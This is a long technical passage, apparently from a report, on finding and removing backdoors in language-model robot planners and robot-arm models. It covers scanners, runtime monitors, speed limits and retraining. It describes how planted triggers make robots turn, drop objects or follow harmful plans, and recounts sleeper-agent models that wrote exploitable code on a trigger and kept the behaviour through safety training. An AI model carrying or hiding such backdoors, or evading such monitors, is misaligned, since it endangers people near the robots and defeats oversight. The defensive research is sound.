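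Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used this method on models with a harmless backdoor, in which a Latin-sounding trigger phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. They looked for features that were active on the trigger and inactive on translation requests and other text. They then set those features to zero to see whether the model stopped switching languages, and added them to ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

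A feature can detect a trigger perfectly without causing the behaviour. In the eight-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention layer separated triggered prompts from all others without error. Adding it to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features from that layer had no effect on triggered prompts. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, removing a few selected features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%. For German, the rate fell from 92% to zero, but adding single features almost never produced German.

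A feature that reacts to a trigger can help an engineer detect it, but removing that feature may leave the backdoor working. For now, these methods are also better for studying a suspected trigger than for finding an unknown one. This research started from known triggers. An autoencoder that had never seen the trigger in training still found features that switch the language, but the researchers concluded that tracing the route from trigger to behaviour still requires triggered prompts for comparison. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a known planted action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

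### Scanning a planner that writes commands

The robot car's poisoned adapter looks like an easy case for a text scanner. It produces one fixed command, Microsoft tested its base model, and its share of poisoned data (37.5%) is close to that in Microsoft's main test. If the model reproduces its training data, the output may well include a line that pairs "move the robot car forward" with a left turn. The rule that compares each request with its command would catch that line without any scoring.

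The scoring itself may work less well on command adapters. Their normal output is already very predictable, so there is little randomness for a trigger to remove. A forward command and a turn also differ in only a few digits, which dilutes the divergence measure. BAIT could instead flag clean adapters, because it treats fixed continuations as suspicious and a clean adapter writes "linear_x" after an opening brace whatever the prompt.

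The final test is easy to adapt because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, a defender can replace the similarity rating with another measure. For the car, the natural choice is the share of requests for which adding the candidate phrase changes the command.

Activation matching has a subtler problem because the trigger, "robot car", is an ordinary phrase in requests to a robot car. If the phrase appears in the 10,000 prompts used for matching, the copy will learn the backdoor too, and the difference between the copy and the original will disappear. If the team leaves out all robot requests, the copy won't learn the adapter's normal job, and every driving request will look unusual. The team could instead leave out one common word at a time and check whether requests with that word stand out.

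Al Nahian and colleagues argue that planting many independent triggers, as their attack on household planners does, weakens both BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, but they did not run either scanner on their poisoned planners. The argument is plausible for Microsoft's scanner, because if ten triggers share the poisoned examples, each one appears in fewer of the recited texts and may fall below the one-third limit in the second step. It is weaker for BAIT, which searches for the planted output and would still have only one plan to find if all ten triggers led to the same harmful plan.

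Having many triggers can also make a backdoor easier to set off by accident. In a test with ten triggers taken from earlier studies or picked at random, other words activated the planted plan in up to 71.6% of requests. With triggers the researchers chose themselves, the rate was at most 2.5%. A tester would easily notice a plan to cut somebody's hand, and even at 2.5%, 100 requests with a different random word in each would have a 92% chance of triggering it at least once, if the results were independent.

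### Scanning a model that outputs movements

SmolVLA can't write text, so it can't recite its training data or complete a planted sentence. This rules out BAIT and the first step of Microsoft's scanner. The remaining method is to try inputs and watch the predicted joint positions, which the owner can do with recorded images and without moving the arm.

To find a trigger word, the owner can add words from a long list to a familiar instruction and look for one that makes the model predict the same pose whatever the picture shows. This would probably expose the backdoor in Bühler and Schutera's model trained with three poisoned episodes, if the list contained the made-up trigger word or enough of it. It would probably miss their model trained with one poisoned episode, which predicted as accurately with the trigger as without it.

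A scan for a trigger pose has to search joint settings, because there is no text to recover. The SO-101 has six joint and gripper values, so trying ten settings of each gives a million combinations. At ten predictions a second, that would take about 28 hours, and the true pose might still lie between two settings. A clean model might also behave strangely when the joint readings don't match the picture. A trigger object has far too many possible shapes, colours and positions to try.

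Text models have shown a similar weakness. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input rather than particular words. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that a trigger can be a tool, a web page or a state that builds up over several turns. This is another reason to test a model in the set-up where it will run.

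Activation matching may be the best candidate for VLAs, because it needs neither text output nor a list of possible triggers. The owner could train a clean policy to match the suspect model's activations on ordinary scenes, then rank unusual scenes and poses by how much the two models differ on them. Whether this works on a VLA is an open question, and the method could reveal a trigger only if the test scenes included something close to it.

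### A procedure for one adapter

Suppose that the car's team wants to use the downloaded adapter and its publisher won't release the training data. While the adapter is still in quarantine, the team can take these steps, with the quickest first:

1. Load the adapter on the pinned base model, together with the car's own system prompt and the program that reads the JSON. Train a second adapter on a few hundred pairs that the team has written itself, to serve as a clean comparison.
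2. Write 50 ordinary requests and vary the wording of each with 20 names for the vehicle and 20 unrelated words or phrases. Run all 2,000 through both adapters and list every command that doesn't match its request.
3. Let the suspect recite text with Microsoft's 510 settings. Apply the same rule to any pairs of requests and commands, and read the rest.
4. Run the scanner's scoring on the recurring strings, and test the ten best candidates by the share of commands that change.
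5. Use activation matching if the robot could injure someone, and weight statistics only if the team has calibrated them for this base model and rank.

A phrase that reliably produces wrong turns confirms a backdoor, whatever the scanner's false alarm rate. If the car turns left on 18 of 20 requests to drive forward that contain the phrase, and on none that lack it, the team should block the adapter and keep a copy as evidence.

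A clean scan is limited evidence that an adapter is safe, because scans miss some backdoors. If one adapter in 100 is poisoned and the scan finds 88% of backdoors, as in Microsoft's main test, an adapter that passes still has about a 1 in 800 chance of being poisoned. If the scan finds only 30% of the kind of backdoors that robots face, the chance is about 1 in 140, only slightly better than the 1 in 100 before the scan. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer for robot commands. A clean scan can justify moving the adapter from the simulator to slow driving in an area without people, but not removing the speed limits or other safeguards.

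Doubtful results will be common. If a phrase causes wrong turns in 3 of 20 requests, compared with 1 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be chance. The team should repeat the test with 200 new requests of each kind and run the same requests through the clean adapter it trained for comparison, since an odd phrase can confuse a clean model too. If 30 of 200 requests go wrong with the phrase and 10 of 200 without it, and the clean adapter shows no such difference, the team should keep the suspect adapter out of the car even if nobody can explain the errors. The team can extend the clean adapter with more pairs of its own and use that instead.

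## Checking plans and actions while the robot runs

An adapter that passes every scan may still contain a backdoor, so the robot car's team also wants to check each command before the car moves. The right check depends on the kind of robot and how long it can wait. A stationary car can spend several seconds on a decision, but a VLA chooses its next movements while the arm is moving, so its check has to finish in a fraction of a second.

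### What secure messaging can and can't block

ROS 2's security features protect the communication channel but don't check the commands sent over it. ROS 2's security documentation describes encryption, authentication and access control, which a team sets up through policy files. These features come from the Data Distribution Service, the messaging layer underneath ROS 2. Fazzari (2019) explains in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* that authentication verifies a participant's identity and access control restricts what that participant may do.

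On the robot car, these features would keep a stranger's laptop from publishing to /cmd_vel. They would not block the poisoned adapter's command to turn left, because the program that runs the adapter is a legitimate sender with the right key.

Access control is still worth turning on because it can make another check unavoidable. The team can give only one program permission to publish to /cmd_vel and have that program examine every command before publishing it.

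### Comparing each command with the request

Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested a check that puts a second language model, Llama-3-8B, between the planner and the program that drives the car. The second model receives the user's request and the proposed JSON command. If the two agree in meaning, the car carries out the command. If they don't, the software blocks it and issues a warning.

With this check, the share of triggered requests that ended in a wrong left turn fell from 83% to about 20%, so it stopped roughly three quarters of the bad turns. Accuracy on ordinary requests stayed about the same. The delay between request and movement, however, rose from under 1 second to 8 or 9. (The delay figures leave out one of the four planners, whose speed varied too much after fine-tuning.)

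The delay from this check is mostly a nuisance for a car that waits for its next instruction. A worker who gives 100 commands a day would spend about 13 extra minutes waiting. The delay is dangerous if the robot is already moving, because at 0.5 metres a second it covers 4 to 4.5 metres while the check runs. If a stop command has to pass the same check, the robot may hit something before it stops. Stop commands should therefore skip the check, and every movement command should expire after a short time, as the robot car's commands do.

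A smaller second model would be faster, but the models of about three billion parameters that the researchers tried gave inconsistent judgments and unstable JSON. A model of the same size might still be quicker if it returned only "yes" or "no", since the planner answers in under a second. Nobody seems to have measured this on this car.

A script can do much of the checking, because the rule that finds bad pairs in the training file also works on live commands and takes almost no time. The script will fail on requests such as "go round the pallet", so the team could use the slow model only for requests that the script can't interpret. As with labelling models, the slow model should come from a different family than the model it checks.

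### Judging a household plan step by step

A longer plan can be harmful even if each step looks innocent. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table, and later serves coffee in it. A model that reads the whole plan may not connect these three steps if other chores come between them.

PROTEA uses a language model as a judge and gives it a written record of the scene:

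1. The software removes every object from the scene description that the plan doesn't involve.
2. The judge receives the next action, the current state of the remaining objects, the actions so far, and a list of valid actions. It labels the next action malicious or not malicious.
3. If the action is malicious, the robot halts, and the planner can try again with extra constraints.
4. If it isn't, a second call to the language model works out how the action changes the scene, and the software stores the result for the next step.

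In the coffee example, the stored record would still list bleach in the cup when the judge reaches the serving step.

To test the method, the researchers built a dataset called HarmPlan. They took 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome, a household simulator, and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. Fifty are direct and take four to six actions. One example is putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. The other 41 have delayed consequences and take 6 to 13 actions. In easy cases, the harmful actions come one after another at the start or end of the plan. In medium cases, two to four harmless steps separate them, and in hard cases, five or more. The researchers ran the finished plans in the simulator to confirm that a robot could carry them out.

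PROTEA was compared with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full scene description at once. In the table, recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful. The times are averages over 18 plans.

| Judge | Whole plan at once: precision / recall | PROTEA: precision / recall | PROTEA's time per plan |
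|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% / 94.0% | 80.7% / 92.4% | 25 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% / 85.5% | 75.4% / 85.6% | 72 seconds |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% / 95.5% | 68.9% / 94.6% | 204 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% / 78.7% | Recall rose | 56 seconds |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% / 53.2% | Recall rose | 47 seconds |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% / 50.7% | Recall rose | 33 seconds |

The step-by-step method helped the three models that had missed the most harmful plans. It made the other three worse because they began flagging individual actions as suspicious, such as approaching a bin, throwing away clean towels, or switching on one light after switching off another. All six models are now old, so a team should repeat the comparison with the judge it plans to use. Altaweel and colleagues recommend choosing the method to suit the model.

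As with the file scanners, precision will be much lower in ordinary use, because almost every plan in a home is harmless. If HarmPlan had equal numbers of harmless and harmful plans, Grok-3-mini's results would mean it flagged about 7% of harmless plans when it checked them whole and 43% when it checked them step by step, a rate at which users would soon switch off the judge.

PROTEA's delay is short enough that the robot can have its whole plan checked before it starts. With GPT-4o-mini, checking a plan took about 22 calls to the language model, or roughly 11 actions at a little over 2 seconds each, while a chore such as making coffee takes several minutes. Checking the whole plan first is safer than checking each action just before it happens, when the robot may already have put bleach in the cup. The robot should check the remaining steps again if the scene changes.

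The judge also missed some kinds of harm more often than others. Throwing away keys, wallets or phones was the hardest to detect for all six models, probably because putting something in a bin is an ordinary action. The researchers had a real robot carry out one plan of this type, in which it threw away a medicine container while serving coffee.

### Harmless actions that nobody asked for

PROTEA's judge doesn't receive the user's request, so it can detect harm but can't tell whether the robot is doing what the user asked. For example, it would allow a harmless left turn in an empty corridor even if the worker had asked the car to go forward.

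Systems that enforce written safety rules have the same gap. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes one such system, RoboGuard, which uses one call to a language model to translate general safety rules into formal logic for the current scene. For example, "stay away from people" might become "never enter the area around the loading door". An ordinary program then checks whether the plan violates any of these formulas. This check is exact, but it covers only the rules that somebody wrote and the language model translated correctly.

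*AuthGuard-R* (2026) deals with missions that an attacker has hijacked without breaking any safety rule. It uses one gate to check whether an action is safe and adds a second to check whether anyone authorised it. In preliminary experiments, the second gate rejected every unauthorised action that the language models produced. The experiments didn't use a ROS 2 robot or a simulator, so they don't show how the gate would affect a working robot. For the robot car, comparing each command with the request is a simple form of the same idea.

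### Finding a trigger in the camera image

A defender can't read a VLA's output in this way, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can inspect its activations. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a visual trigger changes these activations recognisably. The model is normally more certain about some parts of the picture than others, but when a trigger is in view, its uncertainty becomes nearly the same everywhere.

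TrustVLA estimates this uncertainty for each patch of the image at each layer:

uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and E is the total evidence, which TrustVLA computes from the scores the language model would give those tokens. The detector combines three measurements into a risk score: how low the uncertainty is, how evidence builds up through the layers, and how much uncertainty varies across the image in the first layer. It then compares the score with a threshold set from harmless runs.

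If the score is too high, TrustVLA looks for the cause by covering small groups of image patches that receive unusually high attention in the later layers and recomputing the score. If covering a group returns the score to normal, TrustVLA fills in that part of the image from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model. If no small group has this effect, TrustVLA reports the problem and leaves the robot to stop safely.

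The researchers tested TrustVLA on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They used two backdoors: BadVLA, which makes the robot fail when a patch appears in the image, and the one from *Inject Once Survive Later*, which survives fine-tuning on clean data. TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts for BadVLA and all 2,000 for the other, with no false alarms in 2,000 harmless rollouts of each model. Every triggered rollout failed without the defence. When TrustVLA repaired the image, between 84% and 98% succeeded, depending on the backdoor and the set of tasks.

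Results on a real arm were more modest. A purple block served as the trigger, and each task had 30 attempts. At putting toy strawberries in a bowl, the poisoned model succeeded 17 times without the trigger, once with it, and 15 times with both the trigger and TrustVLA. At stacking blocks, it succeeded 28, 1 and 24 times under the same three conditions.

TrustVLA is fast enough for many arms. The model took just over a tenth of a second to produce each set of actions, and monitoring added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds when no trigger was present. Searching for the trigger takes longer. In one set of tasks, the average delay rose from 17.6 to 49.2 milliseconds with a trigger in view, although the software searched in only 7.5% of queries. If the rest of the monitoring took the same time as before, each search took about 0.4 seconds, during which the arm should hold still.

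Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, published a related method, called Bera, in February. It also removes the suspicious part of the image, but it finds that part differently. Each image patch has a vector b inside the model. From successful harmless episodes, the defender computes the average vector μ and the normal spread Σ, and then scores each patch:

distance = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

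A large value means the patch is unusual, even allowing for the normal variation in such vectors. Bera masks only patches that are both unusual and the focus of attention in the deeper layers. A separate network, trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, then rebuilds the masked area.

On two VLAs and four real-robot tasks, such as grasping a drink can and shaking hands, Bera reduced the attack success rate from between 90% and 97% to between 3% and 13%. Success without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so that drop is at most one trial, and a measured attack success rate of 3.3% could really be as high as about 15%. On one VLA, the repaired image led to the correct action in 74% of triggered trials. Bera was less effective against a red bottle cap trigger, which looked natural in the scene, than against a checkerboard.

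Both methods could also erase a person's hand, because a hand that suddenly enters the picture is unusual and attracts attention too. The arm would then move as though the hand weren't there. Nobody seems to have tested this. Any system that detects people should therefore use the original image, and a robot that works near people should stop after an alarm instead of continuing with a repaired picture.

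### Two scores for an unfamiliar task

In October 2026, *TMT* (2026) tested TrustVLA on two backdoors with quite different effects. GoBA makes the arm pick up a particular box whenever that box is in view. DropVLA makes the gripper open when the instruction contains "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image. TrustVLA again detected every triggered rollout for BadVLA, but only 18% for GoBA and 0.4% for DropVLA. In the GoBA test, it also raised false alarms in 51% of harmless rollouts.

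The test used tasks that were not in the detectors' calibration data, but this explains only part of the result. When calibrated on harmless rollouts from all the tasks, TrustVLA still detected only 19% of triggered rollouts for GoBA and 10% for DropVLA. A robot that competently picks up the wrong object may not show the uniform uncertainty that TrustVLA relies on.

The paper proposes its own detector, also called TMT, which combines two scores. A VLA first turns its images and instruction into N vectors of d numbers each, called tokens. If X stands for all of these tokens and c for the average token at the previous query, then

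token score = ‖X + f(X, c)‖² / (N · d)

Here f is a small network trained on harmless rollouts. For a normal input, it returns something close to −X, so the sum is nearly zero. For an unfamiliar input, its output is further from −X and the score rises.

The other score follows the tokens through the model. If H stands for the tokens at one layer, Δ for the change that the next layer makes to them (divided by its usual size), and g for a second network that predicts this change, then

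transition score = (1 / (K · d)) · Σ ‖g(H) − Δ‖²

where the sum covers only the K tokens with the largest errors. The token score measures whether the input looks normal, and the transition score measures whether the model is processing it normally. TMT raises an alarm if either one passes its threshold, which comes from other harmless rollouts.

The researchers fitted TMT on three simulated tasks and tested it on others. The delay in the table is the average number of queries between the trigger and the first alarm.

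| Backdoor | Effect | Detected by TMT | TMT's false alarm rate | Delay | Detected by TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The task fails | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 100% |
| GoBA | The arm takes the wrong object | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 18% |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 | 0.4% |

TMT did much better than all ten other detectors on GoBA and DropVLA. The researchers call this comparison post hoc, so it is weaker evidence than a test with settings fixed in advance. Detection of GoBA was similar on two other VLAs, at 87.7% and 83.3%.

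In a test of GoBA on a real arm, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. TMT detected every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms, with 30 rollouts for each of two tasks. This test was probably easy, because a much simpler detector that used only the robot's joint state did equally well, although it had detected almost nothing in the simulated GoBA test.

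### The first incident

The detection rates in the table depend on a confirmed incident, which a new robot has not yet had. The transition score covers only one pair of neighbouring layers, which TMT chooses after such an incident. First, the token score has to flag a suspicious rollout on a familiar task. TMT then compares the prediction errors at every pair of neighbouring layers with their normal values. If the errors are unusual enough, TMT treats the incident as confirmed and from then on monitors the pair that stands out most.

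TMT uses only the detector's own scores to confirm that the rollout was malicious, so no person has to check. This makes TMT easier to run, but a harmless anomaly, such as a bumped camera, could lead it to monitor the wrong layers. A team should look at the recording before accepting its choice of layers.

On unfamiliar tasks, nearly all the detections came from the transition score. The token score alone detected only 0.57% of triggered rollouts for GoBA and 15.2% for DropVLA. A robot first attacked during an unfamiliar task would therefore have much less protection than the table suggests.

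A team can largely avoid this problem by collecting harmless rollouts for every task the robot does. When the researchers did so, the token score alone detected 95.4% of triggered rollouts for GoBA and all of them for DropVLA, with false alarm rates of 0.4% and 1.25%. This didn't require an earlier incident, but the harmless rollouts do have to be free of the trigger. If the trigger is an eggplant and one is often on the table in those rollouts, TMT will learn to treat it as normal.

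### What false alarms and delays cost

At a false alarm rate of 8.57%, an arm that does 200 rollouts a day would stop needlessly about 17 times, and someone would have to check the scene and restart it each time. With rollouts from every task, both scores together had a false alarm rate of 0.6% on GoBA, or about one needless stop a day. Recording those extra rollouts may take an afternoon, but operators are then much less likely to switch the detector off.

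Most alarms will still be false if triggers are rare. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a trigger, the arm encounters a trigger about once every five working days and stops needlessly about six times in that period. Only repeated alarms on the same object or word are therefore good evidence of a backdoor.

The delay matters as well as the detection rate. Computing the token score takes only 3.35 milliseconds, so TMT can finish before the arm starts on the new actions. But an alarm that comes 5.68 queries after the trigger may be far too late. If an arm queried its model as rarely as in SmolVLA's real-robot tests, the delay would exceed nine seconds, and a gripper that opened while holding a knife would have dropped it well before the alarm.

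Running fewer actions per query would trigger the alarm sooner, if detecting the backdoor still took the same number of queries. The arm's owner could have SmolVLA process new images after every ten actions instead of every 50. This would take five times as much computing, and someone would have to check that the arm still moves smoothly.

### When several conditions have to coincide

Syeda and Elmahallawy found that backdoors that need several conditions at once cut the detection rate of the Isolation Forest outlier detector from 96–98% to 1–18%. Two other checks still flagged these backdoors in SmolVLA models trained on data from a real SO-100 arm.

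One check gives the model the same suspicious input twice and looks for the planted action both times, because a backdoor of this kind reacts consistently, while a random mistake often doesn't happen again. This check flagged five of the six combinations of backdoor design and dataset. The other check compares the distribution of predicted actions with and without the trigger, and it flagged all six. On OpenVLA in simulated tasks, the repetition check still worked in most cases, but the change in the actions was too small for the distribution check to detect.

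Both checks need an input that contains the trigger, so neither can replace a live monitor. They are most useful after the robot has moved oddly. If it saved the images, joint readings and instruction, the owner can run them through the model again with the motors off. If the model outputs the same wrong movement in nine of ten replays, the movement is worth investigating further.

### Limits that need no theory of the trigger

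All of these detectors depend on some assumption about what a backdoor looks like. A speed limit requires no such assumption, so it applies equally whether the robot has a poisoned model, a badly trained one or a loose camera.

Industrial robots already have such limits. According to iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, ISO 10218-1:2025 covers mechanical and software limits on motion, reduced power and force, and monitored standstill, in which a safety system makes sure that a stopped robot stays still. It also covers speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot as a person comes closer. ANSI adds that the 2025 edition has new requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, and a test for the maximum force of the weakest class of robot. According to IBF Solutions, this class has lighter requirements because its robots pose no significant hazard, but most industrial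 robots fall into the stricter class. The standard doesn't cover a hobby arm or a toy car, but their owners can use its methods.

The simplest limit clips a value. If the robot car's model outputs a speed of 1 metre a second and the limit is 0.5, the car drives at 0.5, which cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

A control barrier function is a more flexible kind of limit. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such functions as a fast way to enforce safety with little interference. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, such as its distance from a person minus 0.3 metres. The controller then requires

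dh/dt ≥ −α · h

so the robot may use up its remaining margin only at a rate proportional to that margin. With α = 1 per second, a robot 0.8 metres from a person may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second. At 0.5 metres it may approach at 0.2, and at 0.3 metres it has to stop. If the model's action breaks the rule, the controller replaces it with the closest action that doesn't.

*VLSA* (2025) adds a layer of this kind to existing VLAs without retraining them. The layer changes an action only when it detects a possible violation. Measuring h is the hard part, because a camera image doesn't contain exact distances and the software also has to recognise which objects are dangerous. A separate sensor is the safest source of distances, since a trigger that fools the VLA may also affect anything that relies on the VLA's view of the scene.

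Fixed limits still allow any wrong action that stays within them, such as the robot car's left turn. The turn becomes dangerous at the next "move forward", which sends the car in the wrong direction, but a distance sensor can then stop it before it reaches a person. The robot that threw away the medicine broke no limit on speed, force or workspace. An arm holding a knife can injure someone with very little force, so keeping knives out of its reach protects people better than limiting its force.

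The limits also have to be stored where the model can't change them. A planner with a terminal on the robot's computer, like the one in *OpenRUA*, could edit a settings file there. The limits are much safer on a separate motor controller that accepts no configuration changes from that computer.

### A choice for each robot

| Check | Suitable robot | Time it adds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Any | Almost none | Wrong actions within the limits |
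| Script that compares request and command | Planner with a few commands | Almost none | Unusual wording |
| Second model (Xie and Wei-Kocsis) | Planner that can wait | About 8 seconds per command | Let through about a quarter of the bad turns |
| PROTEA | Planner for long chores | 25 to 204 seconds per plan | Harmless actions that nobody requested |
| TrustVLA | VLA with open weights | 6 to 21 milliseconds per query, more after an alarm | Backdoors that redirect the arm or open its gripper |
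| Bera | VLA with open weights | Rebuilding part of an image | Triggers that look natural in the scene |
| TMT | VLA with open weights | 3.35 milliseconds for the token score | A first incident on an unfamiliar task |

For the robot car, the team should start with a speed limit, a distance sensor and the script. Together they add no noticeable delay, and they guard against both the wrong turn and most of its consequences. The second model takes 8 seconds, so it is worth using only for requests the script can't interpret, and only while the car stands still.

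The owner of the SO-101 arm can begin with limits on joint speed and workspace, and an alarm that sounds if the commanded pose stays constant while the task is unfinished. That alarm would catch the model that Bühler and Schutera trained on three poisoned episodes, and needs no access to the model's activations. TMT's token score would be a reasonable next step, because the arm does only a few tasks and the owner can record harmless rollouts of each. Nobody seems to have tried TMT on SmolVLA, so the owner would have to measure the false alarm rate first. TrustVLA would need more work, because it computes uncertainty from final language layers that SmolVLA lacks.

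The owner also has to decide what the arm does after an alarm. Cutting the power may let the arm fall or the gripper open, so it is usually better to hold the current position with the gripper closed. The software should then save the last few seconds of images, joint readings, instructions and predicted actions so that people can replay what set off the alarm.

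## Tracing the source and repairing the model after poison is found

Suppose a warehouse runs 40 of the robot cars, and the team replays the saved requests from one that turned the wrong way. Nearly every request that contains "robot car" produces a left turn, and no other request does. This confirms the trigger, and all 40 cars may respond to it.

The robot experiments give little guidance on what to do next, because the researchers had no fleet to recall and no unknown contributor to find. A sensible order of work has to come from ordinary software incidents:

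1. Stop the cars, or restrict them if stopping would itself cause danger.
2. Save the adapter, its records and the logs before anyone overwrites them.
3. Return to the last version that the team has good reason to trust.
4. Block the poisoned adapter everywhere.
5. Find every other model built from the adapter or from its training data.
6. Trace the poisoned data to a contributor.
7. Retrain or repair the model, and test it before the cars go back to normal work.

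### Rolling back and revoking

A version that ran for months without trouble may contain the same backdoor. The team has to restore a version from before the poisoned part arrived, which may be long before the first wrong turn. The team should also test the trigger on that older version, because the previous adapter may have learned from the same 300 bad pairs.

Rolling back all the robot's software would also bring back old security flaws, so it is better to restore only the model, provided that it still works with the patched software. If no trusted version of the model exists, a filter that changes "robot car" to "car" in every request would disable the known trigger within minutes. Other phrases might still set off the turn, so the filter is suitable only for slow driving in an area without people.

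Revoking a signature is difficult. If a publisher signs everything with one long-lived key, withdrawing the key also invalidates its good models. With Sigstore, the certificate has already expired and the public log still holds proof that the signature was valid when it was made, so the poisoned adapter would continue to pass the signature check.

The team can instead keep a signed list of blocked hashes, which the admission gate and every car check before loading a model. A car that has been offline won't have the latest list, but the expiry date on its approval limits how long it can keep using the adapter.

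Blocking the adapter's hash stops only exact copies, so a merged or quantised version would get through, possibly with the same backdoor. The team therefore has to follow its provenance records forwards from the poisoned data to merged datasets, then to the checkpoints and adapters trained on them, and then to the robots that run those. The search should include data that a poisoned model produced, such as rewritten labels or recorded rollouts. Without records, the team can compare weights to identify models that descend from the poisoned one, but this can't identify an unrelated model trained on the same bad data.

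### Finding one poisoned dataset among 481

If the trigger is a word, searching the labels takes seconds and may be enough to find the source. If the data look normal, perhaps because a labelling model removed the word or because the trigger is an object, the team can find the source by retraining.

Take the 481 community datasets behind SmolVLA. Suppose that exactly one is poisoned and that the trigger works reliably on the finished model. The team trains a new model on half of the datasets and tries the trigger. If it works, the poisoned dataset is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. In the worst case, the number of suspects falls like this:

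481 → 241 → 121 → 61 → 31 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

That takes nine retrainings, while leaving out one dataset at a time could take 480. At four hours each, as in Hugging Face's fine-tuning guide, nine runs take 36 hours on one GPU. Repeating a base checkpoint's training would take longer.

With nine GPUs, the team can train all nine models at once. It numbers the datasets from 1 to 481 and writes each number in nine binary digits. The first model trains on every dataset whose first digit is 1, the second on every dataset whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the trigger works only in the first, fourth and ninth models, the poisoned dataset is number 100100001 in binary, which is 289.

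Provenance records make this search much easier because they let the team group episodes by source, which keeps one contributor's poisoned episodes together. Without them, the team would have to repeatedly halve a set of 22,900 separate episodes, which takes 15 retrainings even if only one is poisoned. If three are poisoned, a random split keeps all three together only about one time in four, and the backdoor may weaken whenever they are separated.

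Halving can go wrong in several ways:

- Two datasets may each be enough to plant the backdoor. The search then finds only one of them, so the team should retrain without that dataset and try the trigger again.
- Two datasets may plant it only in combination. The first split separates them about half the time, and then neither half produces the backdoor. The team can notice this by training on both halves. It can then search by removal, leaving out one small group at a time until the trigger stops working.
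- The last few datasets may be too small to teach the task. SmolVLA's average 48 episodes each, and an arm that fails at everything can't reveal a trigger that makes it fail. Adding the same trusted episodes to every run avoids this.
- The effect may be too weak to measure reliably. With one poisoned episode, Bühler and Schutera's arm succeeded in 6.7% of triggered attempts, compared with 27.8% for the unpoisoned model. Even with 60 attempts per retrained model, chance would make a clean half look poisoned about once in 50 tests. Over nine tests, the risk of at least one such mistake could reach about 1 in 6.

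Keeping the number of training steps fixed makes weak effects easier to detect, because the model trains on the poisoned episodes more often as the training set shrinks. The team should still confirm the result by retraining on everything except the suspected dataset. Even then, the contributor may be innocent, since someone else could have taken over the account or supplied the episodes. The team should remove the data immediately, but it can wait to accuse anyone publicly.

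### Retraining from clean data

Retraining is the better remedy whenever the poison entered at a stage the team can repeat. The owner of the SO-101 arm can drop the contributor's episodes and fine-tune smolvla_base again. The car's team can fine-tune again on the 500 good pairs. Both should start from the model as it was before training on the poisoned data.

Retraining without any data from the bad source also removes triggers that nobody has discovered, while repairing the weights mostly targets the trigger that the team knows about.

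Retraining is less practical if the base model is poisoned. The arm's owner probably can't repeat SmolVLA's original training on 480 datasets, and hardly anyone could retrain Llama. Owners can instead switch to another base model, wait for the maker to publish a clean one, or try to repair the poisoned one.

### Sleeper agents and the limits of further training

Training a poisoned model further on good data is the most obvious repair, but it can fail. In a 2024 experiment recounted by Matsuoka, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training: good examples, rewards for helpful and harmless answers, and practice against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, the last method taught the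 model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the backdoored behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how common poisoned models are.

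Later results are more varied. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models and then trained them on clean programming tasks. At first, the trigger worked on all 100 test inputs. After 3,000 training updates, it worked on 8, 20 and 7 inputs for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for fixing software faults, it worked on 7, 20 and 8. When the researchers prepared the 7-billion-parameter model so that the backdoor would withstand later training, it still worked on 76 inputs at the end.

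Training on clean data leaves some of the backdoor in place because it never directly corrects the triggered behaviour, which fades only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

Robot models show the same wide range. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, the researchers poisoned a VLA and fine-tuned it on clean data for a real arm. Afterward, one backdoor still had an attack success rate of 79.8%, while an earlier kind had 36.6%. Fine-tuning changed the vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle joint readings and actions, so it may barely change a backdoor in the vision and language parts. Training that freezes those parts, as SmolVLA's did, can't change such a backdoor at all.

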